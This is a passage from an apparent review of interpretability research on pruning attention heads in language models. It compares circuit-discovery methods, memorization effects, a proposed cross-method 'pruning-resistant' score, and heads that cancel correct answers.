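The best case for small sets comes from methods that look for the parts a model uses on one narrow task. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different correct answers and gave each part of the model a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

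$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

A part with a mask of 1 keeps its output from the original prompt, and a part with a mask of 0 uses its output from the altered prompt. Training adjusted the masks to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. The table shows what remained.

| Task | Example | Heads kept | Feed-forward blocks kept |
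|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | "Kristi gave it to", after a sentence about Juana and Kristi | 92 (9%) | 23 (72%) |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" | 56 (5%) | 19 (59%) |

Most neurons could be removed even from the blocks that remained, and Haider and colleagues report that the small circuits still agreed closely with the full model. These circuits are small sets of heads, about the size that the sufficiency claim would require.

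However, the other heads were not deleted and still passed on their outputs from the altered prompt, which had the same structure and needed the same type of answer. A head that detects that a name should come next would have much the same output for both prompts, so the method could switch it off with almost no effect on the answer. The 92 heads are enough to determine which name is right, given that the rest of the model supplies everything the two prompts have in common. Deleting the other 932 heads would be a much stricter test.

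The two circuits also overlap little. Only two layers contain heads from both, and the number kept in those layers limits the overlap to at most 10 heads, so together the circuits contain at least 138. If each new task added mostly new heads, a set that covered many tasks would soon stop being small. In OPT-66B, by contrast, the most important heads for different tasks overlapped heavily. The difference in method could explain much of the contrast, since deleting heads reveals general-purpose heads that comparing two similar prompts hides.

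Neither task involves learning from solved examples. Applying the same method to few-shot prompts, with scrambled answers in the altered version, would address the question about induction and FV heads much more directly.

### Different methods keep different heads

Haider and colleagues' method chose very similar heads in Llama-3.2-1B from five random starting points. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but agreement between different methods is a harder test. They also ran other methods on the name task in GPT-2, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. The table compares three methods that kept accuracy above 90%.

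| Method | Heads kept | Kept in the fourth layer | Kept in the last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, which removes connections | 82 | 6 | 11 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP, which removes connections and weights | 59 | 1 | 9 | 93.1% |
| Haider and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 0 | 95.8% |

The 34 heads could all be among the 82, in which case Edge Pruning kept many heads that it could have removed. But the counts in each layer show that at least 10 of the 34 are missing from DiscoGP's set of 59. These two sets, found by different methods, differ substantially, yet both gave the right answer most of the time.

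This is evidence against a unique core for the task, with some reservations. DiscoGP sets removed parts to zero, so the two methods define removal differently. Its circuit usually ranked the right name above the wrong one, but its wider predictions matched the full model's poorly. The set of 34 also has no heads in layer 8 (counting from 0), where the hand-traced circuit has the head that contributes most directly to suppressing the wrong name. Getting the answer right is evidently not enough to show that a method has found the mechanism the intact model uses.

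The choice of pruning criterion can have an even larger effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked GPT-2's heads by the size of their query weights and removed those with the smallest weights first, without retraining. Removing 30% of the heads eliminated 10 of the 26 in the name circuit and cut accuracy from 94.8% to 51.4%. Removing 50% eliminated all the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers. By contrast, random pruning often spared the output heads but removed earlier heads that determine where the output heads attend. With 30% of heads removed at random, the model chose the right name only 36.4% of the time.

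Ranking heads by weight size is clearly a bad method for this task, so the result doesn't count against a unique core. On simple stories, perplexity (uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) was 12 for the intact model, 23 with 30% of heads removed by weight size, and 140 after random pruning. The name circuit had already lost heads it needed in the model pruned by weight size, but a researcher who looked only at perplexity might conclude that the surviving heads included everything important.

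Even a good pruning method keeps different heads for different goals. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on/off switch for each head, penalizing each head left on and any increase in the model's loss. They trained the switches once on Wikipedia articles and once on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction task.

| Model | All heads | Kept for Wikipedia | Kept for LAMBADA |
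|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 471 | 642 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 628 | 775 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 650 | 780 |

These sets perform well by the standard used to choose them. In GPT-2-XL, keeping only the 471 heads chosen for Wikipedia gave a perplexity of 9.2 on new articles, better than the intact model's 10.1, while keeping 471 random heads gave 147. But the pruned model lost much of its ability to recite training data, which this test didn't measure. Given 16 tokens of each passage, the intact model could continue 5,590 passages from its training data word for word, while the pruned model could continue only 315. Many of the heads that were redundant for predicting Wikipedia articles were evidently involved in reciting memorized text.

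Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro state that the two goals selected different heads but don't report how many the sets share. The smaller set could lie mostly inside the larger one, so a common core is still possible. The researchers also chose the final switches by the best result on a single batch of eight text sequences, so some of the difference is probably noise. Repeating the training several times for each goal would show how much of it is.

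Similar disagreements appear when researchers prune individual weights. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) protected the weights of the heads whose removal most hurt performance on reasoning problems. With 20% of its weights removed this way, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% under a standard method based on weight size and activity. The standard method did better on school math problems, at 72.1% compared with 65.4%, so neither criterion identified the best weights to keep for both tasks.

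### What "pruning-resistant" should mean

Whether a head resists pruning therefore depends on the ranking, the data, the level of pruning and the kind of removal, so the label "pruning-resistant" is incomplete without those details.

A stronger version of the term would require agreement between methods. If $M$ sound methods each keep a set of heads $S_m$, the share of methods under which head $h$ survives is

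$$r(h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[h \in S_m]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the head survives and 0 if it doesn't. A method should count as sound only if the model still performs well with the heads it keeps, which would exclude ranking by weight size in the GPT-2 example. The result also needs a baseline. With three unrelated methods that each kept 30% of OPT-66B's heads, about 124 heads would survive all three by chance, which is more than the 92 that count as induction heads at a 2% cutoff.

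Some useful heads would get a middling value of $r(h)$ because another head can replace them. In the invented three-head model, heads 1 and 2 might each survive half the time, while head 3 always survives. A head with a low value may therefore still be useful, and the heads that survive every method may not be sufficient alone.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* shows that some extra heads do harm, contrary to what the definitions so far have assumed. It studies heads in three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on prompts containing four solved examples of a hidden rule. Each example is a pair of digits labeled A or B. Under one rule, the label is A whenever the digits add up to more than 7.

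The experiment first identified heads that respond to the labels in the examples. It then changed the rule the examples followed and measured whether each head pushed the model toward the right answer (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Finally, it set each group's output to zero on 500 new prompts.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task family. The intact models were only 54.6% to 60.8% accurate on these two-choice tasks, so they could barely do them. The smallest gain was 12 more correct answers out of 500. Gains in all six cases are better evidence than any single result, although both task families were tested on the same three models. With mean ablation, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4.

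The two groups can also mask each other's effects. In the 410-million-parameter model on one task family, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so a researcher who tested them only together would have concluded that these heads have no effect.

Ignoring the sign of an effect is a serious problem for importance scores, because the same ranking rule can select mostly heads that hurt on one task family and mostly heads that help on another. When heads were ranked by the absolute size of their effect, the top 20 in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers (heads that hurt) and only 1 of the 27 writers (heads that help) on one task family. On the other, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

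Some of the heads that survive in OPT-66B may be cancellers too, because the gradient score ignores the sign of a head's effect. Researchers could check this with almost no extra computation by also averaging each head's estimated effects with their signs. The standard FV score keeps the sign, so it would probably rank most cancellers low, but the paper did not compare its two groups with FV heads found in the standard way.

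Cancellers also complicate the search for a sufficient set, because adding heads to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. The smallest sufficient set for one task might leave out many of the heads that an unsigned ranking keeps. But deleting cancellers from a general-purpose model would be risky, because their role depends on the task. One group opposed the right answer on the digit rules but supported it on the antonym task, where removing the group lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56.
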